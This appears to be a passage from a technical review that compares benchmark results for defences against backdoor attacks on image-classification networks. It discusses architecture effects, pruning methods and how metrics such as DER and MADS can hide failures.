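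Wu and colleagues also found that triggers that vary by image generally worked less well on VGG-19 than on PreActResNet-18 or ConvNeXt-tiny. They ran equal numbers of clean and triggered images through each network and, for each neuron, calculated the share of triggered images among those that activated it most. The highest share in a layer measures how strongly that layer responds to the trigger. This measure was closely related to ASR and was sometimes low throughout VGG-19. They suggest that skip connections, which VGG-19 lacks, may strengthen the backdoor's signal, but this is only a hypothesis because the three networks differ in many other ways.

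Some defences also worked on one architecture but not another. Trap and Replace confines the backdoor to part of the network and then replaces that part. In CIFAR-100 tests by Abad and colleagues, it left an average attack success rate of about 7% on DenseNet-121 but about 51% on ViT-B/16. Many defences did worst on ViT-B/16 for this dataset.

#### Whether the benchmarks confirm the EfficientNet failure

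Li and colleagues found that ANP reduced EfficientNet-B0's clean accuracy by more than half. Of the other three groups, only Dunnett and colleagues tested an EfficientNet, so only their results can help to check this finding. They used EfficientNet-B3, a larger version.

The results confirm that pruning can do unusual damage to an EfficientNet, but the method responsible was CLP, whose median loss of accuracy was much higher there than on the other networks. ANP differed mainly on MobileNetV3-Large, where its median ASR rose. BNP's loss of accuracy was fairly stable across the four networks, but its ASR varied.

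The 10% limit could have hidden a failure of ANP on EfficientNet, because it would have stopped the pruning long before the model lost half its accuracy. CLP has no such limit and prunes every channel above its threshold. But if ANP had stopped too early, the attack success rate should have risen on EfficientNet-B3, and Dunnett and colleagues describe such a rise only for MobileNetV3-Large.

ANP's collapse therefore probably depended partly on conditions specific to the test by Li and colleagues, such as their network's low starting accuracy or the size of ANP's disturbance. It is less clear whether EfficientNet-B3's larger size also helped. An experimenter could separate these explanations by training both versions to similar accuracies and measuring ASR and clean accuracy at every pruning threshold.

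### What scores and averages can hide

BackdoorBench combines ASR and clean accuracy into one score, the defence effectiveness rate (DER):

$$\mathrm{DER}=\frac{\max(0,\mathrm{ASR}_{pre}-\mathrm{ASR}_{post})-\max(0,\mathrm{ACC}_{pre}-\mathrm{ACC}_{post})+1}{2}$$

A repair that removes a perfect attack without losing accuracy scores 1, and one that changes nothing scores 0.5. But a repair that ruins the network can also score above 0.5, by an amount that depends on the starting accuracy.

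For example, suppose an attack has an ASR of 100%, and a repair reduces it to 0 by making the network assign every image to the same non-target class. Wu and colleagues report a normal accuracy of 93.65% for PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. If the repair lowers this to the guessing level of 10%, the DER is (1 − 0.8365 + 1)/2, or 0.58. VGG-19 normally reaches only 44.94% on Tiny ImageNet. If the repair lowers this to the guessing level of 0.5%, the DER is 0.78, even though this network is no more useful than the first.

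The ARR that Dunnett and colleagues use avoids this problem. It would be 0.89 for the first network and 0.99 for the second.

A model's starting accuracy on clean images also affects its recovery accuracy. In BackdoorBench, Wu and colleagues found that the sum of attack success rate (ASR) and recovery accuracy was lower on datasets with more classes, and concluded that recovery is harder when there are more classes. Part of this shortfall would remain even if a defence removed the backdoor completely, because a PreActResNet-18 classifies only 57.81% of clean Tiny ImageNet images correctly and so would still misclassify about 42% of triggered ones.

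The RDR used by Dunnett and colleagues adjusts for this, and its median still rose from CIFAR-10 to traffic signs to Tiny ImageNet for most methods, so recovery seems harder on the larger tasks. Even FT-SAM and SAU, the two methods with the most reliable ASRs, often failed to restore the true class.

A method can have a low median ASR and still fail often. Suppose one method reduces ASR to 0% in 60 of 100 tests and leaves it at 100% in the other 40, while a second reduces it to 5% in every test. The first has the better median, but most defenders would prefer the second. Dunnett and colleagues found that Fine-Pruning, BNP and CLP similarly had low median ASRs but many high values.

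Means can also hide a split between networks, as they appear to in the ImageNet-1K results of Abad and colleagues. After NAD, average clean accuracy was 0.1%, the level of guessing among 1,000 classes, and average ASR was 50%. ASR was also 50% for networks that had never been poisoned, so the backdoor cannot be the reason. NAD probably ruined every network, with about half assigning every image to the target class, for an ASR of 100%, and the rest assigning every image to some other class, for an ASR of 0%. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, average ASR was 42.9%, which is what seven networks would give if three had an ASR of 100% and four had an ASR of 0%.

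Consistency can be misleading too. Abad and colleagues measure how much a defence's ASR changes between image sets with the mean absolute difference score:

$$\mathrm{MADS}_d=\frac{1}{E\,|D|}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\sum_{i=1}^{|D|}\left|\mathrm{ASR}_{d,e}^{D_i}-\mu_{d,e}\right|$$

Here $d$ is the defence, $E$ is the number of experiments, $|D|$ is the number of image sets, and $\mu_{d,e}$ is the average ASR over the image sets in experiment $e$. A low score means the ASR was similar across all the image sets. I-BAU had one of the lowest scores, but it reduced clean accuracy on ImageNet-1K to between 1% and 2%.

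Results can also vary by chance alone. Abad and colleagues repeated a test ten times on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, with a BadNets backdoor and a poisoning rate of 0.5%. Clean accuracy stayed about the same for most defences, but ASR varied greatly for more than half of them. The test did not include pruning, but Wu and Wang had seen similar variation with ANP against Blend when the defender had only 50 clean images.
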